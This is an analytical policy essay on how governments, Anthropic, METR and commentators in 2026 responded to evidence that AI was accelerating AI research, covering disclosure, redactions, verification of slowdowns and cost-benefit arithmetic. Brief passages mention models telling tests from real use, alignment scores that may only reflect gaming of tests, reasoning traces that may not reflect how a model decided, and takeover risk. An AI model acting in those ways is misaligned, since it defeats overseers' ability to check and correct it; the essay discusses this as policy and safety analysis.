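If the new model makes research 20% faster, a 14-day wait delays research by a little over 2 days. If it doubles the speed, the delay is 7 days. A 90-day legal wait would cause delays of 15 and 45 days in the same two cases. The rule is useful in that it delays research more when self-improvement is stronger, but 14 days is too short to matter much in either case.

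The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50. He now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure and that the driver should stop. As an optimistic case, he supposes that dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 84 days, and only 42 if each new model doubled the speed of research.

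The six-week postponement is likely to delay Anthropic more than one 14-day wait. It would delay the next model by about six weeks if everything else depended on that training run, and by less if staff used the time to improve the run. Outsiders can't tell how long the run would have waited anyway, for chips or other reasons. Even so, the two measures are the clearest case in 2026 of a developer delaying work soon after finding that its research had sped up. Publishing that finding may have added to the pressure, though Amodei had already committed himself in September.

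### The White House accord and President Trump

The American government first responded with voluntary measures. In early August it introduced an optional security review for advanced models before their release, although the details were unclear. On September 29 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by company boards.

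Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu presents it as Washington's response to an alarming run of AI safety failures, not to evidence that AI was speeding up its own development. Amodei signed but called it only "a start". The signers left room for future laws or regulations. In December, the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

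Auditors might delay a particular model by finding a fault in it, but the accord didn't require any company to slow its research. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump used the same occasion to support building data centres quickly. More computing power would probably speed up AI, so the day's events may have done more to speed up progress than to slow it.

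Trump had rejected the warnings two weeks earlier. The day after Amodei's first essay, he said that "very negative forces" were raising fears about things that "won't happen". Asked whether the industry should slow down or face more regulation, he said that the government could set guardrails, but that the United States was ahead of China and "whoever wins AI wins". On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", AP (2026) reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*.

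These remarks dispute the danger and barely mention the speed. Trump didn't cite a measurement of self-improvement as a reason to hurry, but someone who shares his view of competition with China easily could. If automated research can widen a lead, METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace would be a reason to build more data centres.

After Amodei's September essay, Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, called for a national law that would allow the government to block unsafe models, and for a ban on selling the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China. Export controls would slow Chinese developers and might let American ones be more careful. But they could also make it harder to reach the agreement with China that Amodei's plan eventually needs.

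### Britain's warning

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, came closer than Trump did to responding to evidence of self-improvement. While answering questions from a committee of MPs on November 30, he read from a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had sent him the day before (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development". It said it was highly uncertain how far this would eventually go, including whether AI could ever build more capable AI without any human involvement.

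Liam Byrne, the MP who had raised the subject, went further, telling Burnham that the urgent debate of the past month was about companies beginning to use AI to improve AI "without humans in the loop". No published measurement showed this happening, and METR had found that AI working unaided could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. But the timing suggests that November's disclosures by METR and Anthropic had reached Parliament.

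Burnham had other reasons for concern. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. Burnham also mentioned a cyberattack the previous week on the ministry for work and pensions, which showed signs that AI had helped the attackers. The attack, the doubts about safeguards and the evidence of acceleration all contributed to his warning, but his remarks don't show how much each mattered.

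Burnham warned that AI was nearing a "dangerous tipping point" (Self, 2026, *Burnham: AI is nearing a ‘dangerous tipping point’*). In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He wants the G20, a group of large economies, to reach an agreement in 2027. Britain did not limit automated research in the meantime. If AI research keeps its present pace, several generations of models may come out before the G20 agrees on anything.

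### Warnings, promises and rules

The table sorts the main events by the evidence that people cited and by what they did about it.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Main evidence cited | Kind of response | Slowdown announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Anthropic's essay | Internal measurements of AI's contribution to research | Statement | None |
| July 28 | Employees' statement | Developers' belief that they may be close to automating research | Statement | None |
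| September 8 | Coxon's resignation | What insiders believe and how companies behave | Personal decision | None |
| September 12 | Amodei's first essay | Faster progress caused by AI, and the Hugging Face breach | Voluntary commitment to outside evaluators | None |
| September 29 | White House accord | Safety failures | Voluntary commitment to controls and audits | None |
| November 30 | Amodei's second essay | AI overtaking people in more fields, and faster change | Voluntary commitments and a proposed law | 14-day waits and a postponed training run |
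| November 30 | Burnham's warning | Evidence of acceleration, weak safeguards and a cyberattack | Statement | None |

None of these events produced a binding rule. They don't include proposed laws, such as laws on reporting, which can take years to pass. A statement can still help bring about a law, as the employees hoped theirs would, but anyone who counted statements as slowdowns would greatly overestimate the effect the evidence had had by December.

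Critics of publication expected a visible accident to alarm people more than a number would. American politicians' reactions mostly support this view, since Gottheimer cited security breaches and the White House accord followed a series of breaches. Burnham's warning is the best evidence against it. People inside the companies talked about self-improvement much more than American politicians did, but most of these insiders could have known about it without a published measurement.

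Publication may nevertheless have made the insiders' warnings more effective. When Amodei wrote in September that AI was speeding up its own development, a sceptical reader had only his company's word for it. After November 5 the reader could check his claim against METR's independent estimate. Such an estimate could make politicians more likely to act on a chief executive's warning, even if they quote only the chief executive.

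### What the polls can show

Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC (2026) found that 64% of adults held this view in a poll published on October 8, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. They included majorities of both parties, and only 8% of adults said AI was moving too slowly. Our World in Data (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* and found more negative than positive views in each. It also reports a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 73% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

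A politician who wanted to slow AI down could cite these numbers as evidence of public support, but they don't show that measurements of self-improvement produced that support. People may think AI is developing too fast because they worry about their jobs, their children's schooling or a data centre nearby. The October poll also came a month after Coxon's resignation and a month before METR's assessment of Anthropic, so it can't have captured any reaction to the assessment.

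Repeating the poll would help only if the effect were large. For results near 64%, the difference between two polls of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If 10% of adults heard about a new measurement and a fifth of them changed their answer, the national figure would move by 2 points, which would probably be too small to detect. Even a 5-point change could be due to something else that happened between the two polls.

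A survey experiment avoids both problems. Researchers would randomly assign 1,000 people to read about a measurement and another 1,000 to read about something unrelated, then ask both groups the same questions. If a fifth of the first group changed their answer in the same direction, the groups would differ by 20 points, far more than chance could explain. Since both groups would take the survey at the same time, other news would affect them equally.

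In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, Menon and Zhang gave American adults different forecasts of when AI would transform the economy, and found that the dates did little to change which government policies people supported. This suggests that a shorter timeline may not produce political pressure by itself. But their questions were about work and automation, and people might react differently to evidence that developers were losing the ability to check what their AI was doing.

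Researchers could test how evidence about AI self-improvement affects support for a binding limit. One group would read METR's estimate that Anthropic had doubled its pace, a second would read an account of the Hugging Face breach, a third would read Coxon's reasons for resigning, and a fourth would read nothing about AI. If the account of the breach raised support by 15 points and METR's estimate raised it by 3, the critics would have a strong case that accidents matter more than numbers. A fifth group could read both the estimate and the account of the breach, to test whether they are more persuasive together, as Amodei presents them.

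The researchers should also ask participants whether the government ought to help American developers stay ahead of China. A figure that raised support for a limit by 10 points might raise support for racing China by 15, and the researchers would miss this if they asked only about the limit. Ideally, some participants would be legislators' staff, since few voters will ever read a measurement of AI research and reading them is part of the staff's job.

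## Who gets to see the measurements

A measurement can persuade legislators only if they see it. Developers hold most of the data on automated research. Chan and Huamani thought METR's November findings were significant because most details about AI and its risks had come from the companies. A developer can publish all its data, keep it secret, or choose one of several options in between.

### From full publication to secrecy

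| Form of disclosure | What the public learns | What regulators learn | What rivals learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The result and how to check it | The same | The result and how to repeat the test |
| Headline result only | A conclusion to take on trust | The same, unless they can demand more | The size of the speed-up |
| Delayed release | Everything, but late | The same, unless they get an early copy | Methods that may be out of date |
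| Confidential report to a government | Nothing, or a total for the industry | The company's figures | Nothing, unless someone leaks them |
| Outside evaluator, with redactions by the company | An independent conclusion and part of the evidence | The same, unless they see the full version | The conclusion and the subjects of the secrets |
| Secrecy | Rumours and leaks | What they can compel or find out for themselves | What they can infer, or learn from staff they hire |

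Measurements are easiest to publish in full when they cover models that anyone can use. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) includes METR's tests of public models, its methods, robustness checks and an appendix on how it estimated the difficulty of tasks. Readers can check the results for errors, and developers can build similar tests. But companies' internal models are ahead of their public ones, so results from public models are somewhat out of date.

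Anthropic's February risk report gave mostly headline results from the company's internal research tests, its monitoring for signs of acceleration and its staff survey, and left out the underlying data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* does not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave the data out, although the evaluators had seen some of it through other work with the company.

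Delaying disclosure makes a secret less valuable, because rivals may have found the same method by the time it comes out. It also makes a warning less useful. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* describes the time between an internal advance and its disclosure as the window in which oversight "either happens or doesn't". One of METR's November reviews covered the models that Anthropic had on July 15, 16 weeks earlier. If Anthropic was moving at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it used to make in about 32.

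Governments already have some confidential access. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the most capable models before their release, according to a minister's written answer in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026). These tests show what a finished model can do, but a regulator would need the company's own records to learn how soon the next model will arrive or how much of the development work AI did.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The company therefore prefers to let in outside evaluators, and wants them to understand its systems about as well as it does and then share evidence and conclusions with the public. The November assessment tested how much evidence would be left to share.

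### The redactions in METR's assessment

Anthropic could have vetoed the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues, who expected the terms to be different in future. Its terms for METR were less strict for the November assessment, when METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could still remove non-public information without METR's agreement.

METR used its right to disclose that evidence was missing. It opened the assessment with a summary of the redactions, and a later section included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also described some redactions where they mattered in the text. METR says these descriptions cover every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

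According to Bot Mutiny, METR listed three groups of withheld material:

- key intermediate measures, which come between the raw data and the overall result
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

Readers can still examine the public scores on the capability index, and some have drawn their own trend lines through them. They can't check METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI or for seeing no obvious bottleneck ahead. They also have no figures for separate stages of training, which might show whether AI is speeding up the most important work or only the easiest. The bottleneck finding matters most for predicting what happens next, since a company that has doubled its pace may be about to level off or double it again.

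Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the redacted evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret it. Someone who read the full version might be more worried but not much more certain.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities. Anthropic dropped this check partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public therefore has no independent evidence on whether Anthropic is moving resources towards safety as its research speeds up. This gap differs from the redactions because even METR doesn't know what the check would have found.

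Anthropic says it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other developers. That is plausible for much of the list, since a competitor could plan its own research better if it knew which bottleneck had held Anthropic up and how much a new algorithm had helped. It is less convincing for a forecast that gives only a model's scores and no method. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it other reasons to be careful with forecasts, and outsiders can't tell which reason explains which redaction.

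METR's position is awkward too. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't own shares in it or depend on it financially or operationally. METR is unpaid, but it can't do this kind of study without Anthropic's data, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without publishing any secrets. Anthropic has begun working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, but neither has published a second opinion on the acceleration estimate.

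### Requests from Parliament and Congress

On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British parliamentary committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026) refused on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. White called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

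Byrne (2026) replied by letter the same day and asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material but said Anthropic could still show it to a committee. He also thought the company's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

The second request is harder to refuse on the grounds that Anthropic gave. A parliamentary committee doesn't train models, so the information could speed up a competitor only if someone leaked it. A leak is a real risk because politicians and their staff are less used to guarding technical secrets than evaluators are. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting a few people read the report in a secure room without taking copies.

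The journalist Kelsey Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agrees, and thinks Congress should ask for the full report and everything else Anthropic and its chief executive know and think about the subject. He would have liked fewer redactions in the public version but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report.

Unlike a request, a congressional subpoena can compel an American company to produce documents. Members could read them in private, though the Constitution also protects a member who reveals them in a speech to Congress. The larger harm might come later, if companies that expect Congress to obtain whatever they show an evaluator let evaluators see less. A standing legal duty would reduce that problem, because a company could no longer protect its data by turning evaluators away.

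### The quarrel over secret development

The argument about secrecy is older than METR's assessment. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, published an essay called *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Kokotajlo argued that a secret project would be unsafe because few people could notice and fix its problems, and unethical because it would give a handful of people enormous power without anyone else's consent.

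Kokotajlo wanted companies to publish their most relevant internal metrics and let employees talk about how they use AI internally. He also wanted at least ten thousand outside researchers to get closely monitored access to every model a company uses, so they could look for flaws and study how to make the models safe.

He once thought that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder, but he came to expect them to race about as hard as they could anyway. He also expected the Chinese government to find out what American companies were doing even if the American public didn't. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which stayed secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

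One critic replied that this comparison doesn't settle the question for American companies, which probably don't spy on each other as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the bomb project. Kokotajlo's measures could speed up those companies and open-source developers. Metrics and employees' remarks could point them to the right line of research, and good results could help a rival secure very large investments. Access to the models would also let rivals train their own models on the outputs.

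A defender of the essay answered that these are good reasons for one company not to publish alone, but that a rule requiring every company to publish would have different effects. Suppose one developer leads another by four months, and its disclosures save the other a month of work. If only the leader publishes, its lead falls to three months. If both must publish and each saves a month, the lead stays at four.

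In this example, though, both developers also reach the dangerous capability a month sooner. A rule for everyone removes the leader's competitive reason for secrecy, but not the public's reason to worry about acceleration. To address that worry, the defender argued that investors and people in the industry already know roughly what is happening, while everyone else can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. If so, openness would speed up progress only a little and might prompt a wider response.

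The critic said the rule might reduce investment in new algorithms, because a company earns less from a discovery it can't keep secret. Neither side could say how large this effect would be. The critic also worried that equal disclosure might favour the wrong companies. Ideally, information would flow from reckless developers to careful ones, but a careful developer may lose more from disclosure if it also spends the most on protecting its secrets.

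The two sides disagreed less by the end of the exchange. The critic accepted that more transparency would probably increase spending on safety, and put the chance that public pressure would reduce it at 2% to 20%. They still disagreed mainly about how much the published information would help competitors. That depends heavily on whether the rule covers only figures, such as speed-up ratios, or also access to the models.

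### When anyone can publish, or anyone can refuse

A rule can also help when the people who hold a measurement want the same thing but disagree about whether to publish it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member decides for everyone, even if all the others think acting would do harm.

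Suppose publishing a measurement would do a net harm of one unit. Five organisations hold it, and each makes its own estimate of the effect, with independent errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one unit. Each will publish if its estimate is above zero. A single organisation makes that mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

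1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%

With ten organisations, the chance rises to about 82%, even though each is as careful as before. If the five instead agreed to publish only when at least three were in favour, the chance would fall to about 3%.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should compare their reasons before acting or, if they can't, defer to what the group would probably decide. An organisation that wants to publish should ask why the others with the same figure have not published it. They may know of a risk it has missed, or they may just have been waiting for someone else to publish first.

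The same arithmetic applies in reverse when any member of a group can block publication, because the most pessimistic member then decides for everyone. If publishing would do one unit of good and each of five organisations has a veto, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly blocks it. Anthropic's right to redact gave it a veto over each piece of evidence, so the curse is as much a warning about excessive secrecy as about careless publication.

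The calculation exaggerates the problem when people have read the same arguments and tend to make the same mistakes. It also assumes that they share a goal. A company that removes a figure to protect its share price has a different goal rather than a mistaken view of the public interest, so asking it to consult others wouldn't help. In such cases, someone without a stake in the company needs to make the decision.

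### Reporting proposals and current laws

Current laws don't require developers to report how much AI speeds up their research. CSET observed that early transparency laws for frontier AI did not focus on indicators of research automation. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, comes fairly close to requiring this. Large frontier developers must publish their approach to catastrophic risk, report serious safety incidents to the state, and regularly send it summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. A developer could describe automated research in these summaries, but the law doesn't require a speed-up ratio or the share of work that is automated.

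The law also lets a developer remove trade secrets from what it publishes. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secrets, and must keep the full version for five years. METR's table of withheld evidence serves a similar purpose, but METR wrote it as an outsider who had seen the material, whereas under the Californian law the company describes its own redactions.

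The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. These duties, too, mainly concern the dangers of AI rather than the pace of research, so a company could comply fully while its research doubled in speed.

The organisations that want better reporting disagree about how much of it should be compulsory. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), OpenAI asked frontier developers and governments to keep measuring and reporting AI's effects. The request was broad and let developers choose what to measure. OpenAI's own 2026 publications are more specific, but the company can stop them or change the indicators at any time.

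In their work on metrics from the research organisation GovAI, Chan and colleagues want companies and non-profits to start tracking automation, with government support. They suggest publishing an industry total in place of the most sensitive figures, but this protects those figures less than it seems to when there are few companies. Suppose four developers have an average speed-up of 1.8, and one knows its own is 1.5. It can work out that the other three average 1.9. With only two developers, each could calculate the other's figure exactly.

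CSET wants governments to improve access to existing indicators and develop new ones. It leaves policymakers a range of options, which fits its finding that experts disagree about what the data would prove. A government would need to settle on particular indicators to impose a limit, but if it mainly wanted to avoid surprise, it could collect many and see which were informative.

The Institute for Progress asks companies and industry bodies to publish information on trends in automated research. It wants Congress to legislate for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and transparency about how companies manage the risks. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body. A regulator without expert staff would have little way to tell whether the confidential figures it received were accurate.

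In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that confidential checking can work yet. An auditor needs a clear claim and an accepted method for testing it. Cotra argues that for loss-of-control risk, companies don't make standardised safety claims that someone could verify, and nobody has settled how to measure whether an AI system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests. Cotra concludes that the field can't develop safety standards while it has to rely on judgements whose basis outsiders can't see.

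This is a strong objection to leaving everything to a trusted evaluator. An accountant's short statement is useful because other accountants know which checks it required, but there is no agreed procedure for reaching a judgement like METR's that AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Researchers could develop one faster if they could criticise METR's reasoning in detail, which may not require all of Anthropic's data. METR could publish its procedure with invented numbers so that others could look for mistakes in the method, though not in how METR applied it.

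### Verifying a joint slowdown

Competitors that agree to slow down need measurements for a different purpose, which is to find out whether the others are keeping their word. Suppose two developers agree to stop automated research for six months. If one cheats and gets away with it, it gains G months of lead. If the other catches it, the agreement collapses and the cheater loses something worth L months. When p is the chance of getting caught, cheating doesn't pay if

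p > G / (G + L)

With a gain of 6 and a loss of 4, the chance of detection must be above 60%. If AI then makes secret research twice as productive, the gain rises to 12 and the chance must be above 75%. So faster self-improvement requires better monitoring, just as more of the progress is in software that outsiders can't see.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that an arms agreement needs enough transparency to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it threatens the state's security. Often no level of inspection meets both conditions. One of their cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had to visit sensitive sites to look for banned weapons, and what they saw could also help Iraq's enemies attack it. The United States did use the inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services.

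AI developers similarly fear that an inspector who checks a training run will learn how to repeat it. Suppose there are three ways to monitor the agreement above. Readings of a data centre's power use catch a cheat 30% of the time and reveal nothing valuable. Logs of what the chips are doing catch a cheat 70% of the time but reveal methods worth one month of lead. Inspecting the code catches a cheat 95% of the time but reveals methods worth six months. If each developer will give up at most two months of lead, the logs are good enough when the agreement requires a 60% chance of catching a cheat. If it requires 75%, only inspecting the code is good enough, and the developers can't agree because that reveals more than they will accept.

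Better technology could make an agreement possible again, for instance by raising the logs' detection rate to 80% without exposing more information. IFP therefore proposes a consortium of government and industry to build and test verification tools, along with prizes, hardware testbeds and a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing power without the other side's cooperation. These would be less intrusive than an inspection but, like satellite photographs of missile sites, would reveal little about software.

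How easily an agreement can be checked also depends on what it limits. If a treaty capped progress at 1.5 times the old pace, an inspector with METR's evidence couldn't tell whether Anthropic had complied, because the estimate varies so much with the method of analysis. A ban on training runs above a certain size would be easier to check, though a developer could respond by putting more effort into better algorithms. To check an agreement to move computing power from capabilities to safety, inspectors would need to verify the figure that METR didn't get to check at Anthropic.

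A trusted intermediary can ease the trade-off by examining everything and reporting only whether a developer complied. METR's work with Anthropic showed that a frontier company will let outsiders see a good deal of its private data on similar terms. But Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and an inspector who has to accept refusals can't rule out cheating. A Chinese developer would also have little reason to trust an American non-profit that depends on American companies for access, and American companies would probably feel the same about a Chinese inspector. Both sides might accept a joint team, or tamper-resistant hardware that reports only a few agreed facts.

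The two governments are still far from this. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. A hotline could prevent a misunderstanding after an accident, but each side would share only what it chose to. IFP wants the United States to use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures before anyone has agreed to a slowdown, since building the tools may take longer than negotiating the agreement.

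## How supporters and critics add up the effects

Adding up the effects of publication requires a common unit, and few people in the dispute have chosen one. Paul Christiano came closest in 2023, when he ran the parent organisation of the group that became METR. He was writing about tests of language-model agents, not figures on self-improvement, and he guessed most of his numbers, but his argument shows what one would need to know to calculate a total.

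### Christiano's estimate

Christiano wanted evaluators to share their test tasks, their results and detailed accounts of what agents could and couldn't do. He would also have shared small improvements in agent design when they were hard to separate from the results.

He expected the main benefit to be that AI would take fewer people by surprise. A company that underestimates its model may spend too little on protecting it from theft, or wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. Governments respond to dangerous capabilities, so he thought information about them would strongly influence policy unless a major accident did so first. He guessed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk of an AI takeover by "tens of percent".

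He thought the harm from acceleration was much smaller, because the people most eager to scale up AI were already short of chips, money and staff and had the least to learn from a report. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing were 5 to 10 times as large as that harm.

Christiano's exception for accidents matters more now than when he made it, because American politicians in 2026 cited security breaches much more than measurements. By his reasoning, publishing measurements therefore contributes less. But governments can't learn from a breach how soon the next generation of models will arrive, so breaches replace only part of the information that measurements provide.

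### One day now for half a day later

Christiano thought the harm would be small, partly because he expected faster progress now to mean slower progress later. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, they would leave a growing backlog of cheap improvements, called an overhang, which a modest investment later could deliver all at once. Working on agents early would make these improvements while the underlying models were still weak.

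Suppose publication speeds up AI by one day now, and the later slowdown gives back r days. Time may be more valuable later, so let each of those days be worth v of today's. The net effect, in today's days, is

net effect = r × v − 1

Christiano guessed that r was about 0.5 for work on agents and that v was about 2, which gives a net effect of zero. He was open to values of r from 0 to 0.9. With v still at 2, the net effect is a loss of one day at r = 0 and a gain of 0.8 days at r = 0.9.

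He thought v could well be higher than 2. Safety researchers with more powerful models can study failures like the ones they fear, and governments pay more attention once AI is impressive. If v is 4 and r is 0.5, the gain is one day. But if r is 0, the loss is one day however valuable later time is.

The value of r also depends on which kind of progress speeds up. Christiano pointed out that r must average zero across all kinds of progress, because moving everything forward by a day brings every later date one day closer. If r is positive for software, it must be negative for something else, and he thought it was negative for chips. This complicates the case for publishing to investors, because much of the money in the AI boom goes into data centres and power, where earlier spending may not lead to a later slowdown.

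He also imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with worse computers and a larger research community. He thought this would have reduced the risk, because further scaling would have been too expensive. He was less confident about speeding up AI progress in 2023, and expected it to do some harm, because society was by then working much harder to adapt to AI.

### What happens when AI does part of the research

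If AI speeds up AI research, an early gain might multiply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, model the central feedback loop: better algorithms produce more capable models, which help to find better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

loop strength = return to research × research effort gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency

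Suppose that hiring more researchers would eventually make algorithms 10% more efficient without help from AI. With a loop strength of 0.6, the better models add another 6%, the models after that add 3.6%, and the total levels off at about 25%. With a loop strength of 1.2, the better models add 12%, the next ones add 14.4%, and the additions keep growing. When the loop strength is above 1, progress accelerates even if the supply of people and chips stays fixed. The paper's term for this is self-sustaining acceleration.

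Cunningham and colleagues use older data to estimate the return to research at 1 and the last number at 6.5, measuring capability with Epoch AI's index. With these values, the loop is self-sustaining if each extra index point raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimate that it raises productivity by about 9%, by spreading the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That makes the loop strength about 0.6.

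Other estimates of uplift change the result a good deal. Kwa's figure of 2.8, from a METR note, would give about 7% per point. Cotra's November estimate of a tenfold labour uplift, spread over the same 16 points, would give about 15%, close to the threshold. Later models score higher, which would lower the 15% figure. All three calculations also assume that research speeds up as much as the people doing it, although experiments still need chips.

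The threshold is just as uncertain. The calculation assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the paper also cites an estimate of ten times. If the higher estimate is right and research effort grew no faster than assumed, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so an effect of 9% would be enough. But research effort may be growing faster than the paper assumes, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. In a METR note, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

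Christiano's argument is about days, though, and a lead can grow in capability without growing in time. Suppose a published result saves developers one day of research today, and their staff and chips triple every year. A year from now they could do the same work in a third of a day, so a dangerous capability due then would arrive only a third of a day early, and r would be two thirds. AI's own help doesn't raise r, because better AI also arrives sooner.

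The table applies the paper's basic model to other dates, again with staff and chips tripling each year.

| Time until the dangerous capability | Days given back (r) | Net effect if v is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 0.89 | +0.78 days |
| 12 months | 0.67 | +0.33 days |
| 6 months | 0.42 | −0.15 days |
| Any, if staff and chips stop growing | 0 | −1 day |

Self-improvement lowers r by bringing the dangerous date closer, which leaves less time for the number of staff and chips to grow. In the last row, AI causes all further acceleration, and everything that follows happens exactly one day earlier.

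For r to be negative, publication has to do more than give a head start. Suppose a capability would take 24 months to develop with fixed staff and chips, but investors respond to a striking chart by funding 10% more research effort throughout. Developers gain about three days in the first month and more than two months in total by the end, because the extra effort continues and each improvement helps with the next.

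The whole day gained can also be lost later. In an extreme example from the paper, better algorithms help only as far as the computing power available for training allows. If chips are the limit, developers who find an algorithm a day early can't benefit from it until they have more chips, so r is 1.

A temporary burst of AI progress has a similar effect. Suppose training involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one. Halving that process's computing lowers the total from 100 to 75, and halving it again lowers the total to 62.5, but the total can never fall below 50. A developer who gets close to that limit early can make little further progress until the other process can be improved too.

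Some evidence supports limits of this kind. In an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements quickly, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Mowshowitz, however, reports that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic in the autumn. METR's evidence covers a whole company rather than one narrow task, so I would give it more weight if Anthropic had not redacted so much of it.

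Christiano expected AI's growing share of research to make little difference to his total. The growing share would make later days harder to win back, but also more valuable because AI would be doing safety research too. In the six-month row of the table, raising v from 2 to 4 changes a loss of 0.15 days to a gain of 0.69 days. The gain depends on AI speeding up safety work about as much as other work, which Chan and colleagues doubt.

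### Habryka's objection and what would have happened anyway

Christiano had another reason not to worry about speeding up agents. An agent that solves a problem in steps people can read is easier to check than a larger model that solves it internally. He thought the world would be safer if good agents let developers reach a given level of capability with weaker models.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted that developers would build agents by splitting tasks into readable pieces, because this didn't seem to improve performance much at the time. He expected companies to train agents end to end instead, rewarding success in complicated environments, and thought this was among the worst approaches for making AI auditable. Christiano replied that such training would make at most a marginal difference to performance. He expected models to keep gaining from writing out their reasoning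 and using tools.

Habryka was more accurate about training, since developers train reasoning models by rewarding correct results, and those models best explain the jump and the faster trend that Epoch AI found. Christiano was right that writing out the reasoning would matter more, since these models depend on it. The two still disagree about safety, because readable reasoning is reassuring only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and Habryka predicted that it would do so less and less.

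The jump looks like an overhang that developers released once they invested in this kind of training. Christiano expected a slowdown to follow, but the trend afterwards was faster. *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that the slowdown might still come. If reinforcement learning drove the recent gains, developers could probably keep scaling it at that rate for little more than another year. Even then, if time horizons doubled every 3.5 months instead of every 7 for two years, they would end up about ten times longer than on the old trend. By November, METR had found faster growth at Anthropic and no sign of a slowdown.

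Habryka still thought sharing information about models' capabilities was good overall. Christiano agreed that one could support sharing it just because agents are safer, or just because understanding is valuable.

Another participant in the discussion thought the most important question was what people would have done anyway. In 2023, for example, somebody gave an agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity. If people were bound to try this, a careful test beforehand was an improvement, but building a much better version, or building it much sooner, was harder to justify. The argument is less reliable when several companies each take a risk because they expect the others to, since then none of their actions was bound to happen.

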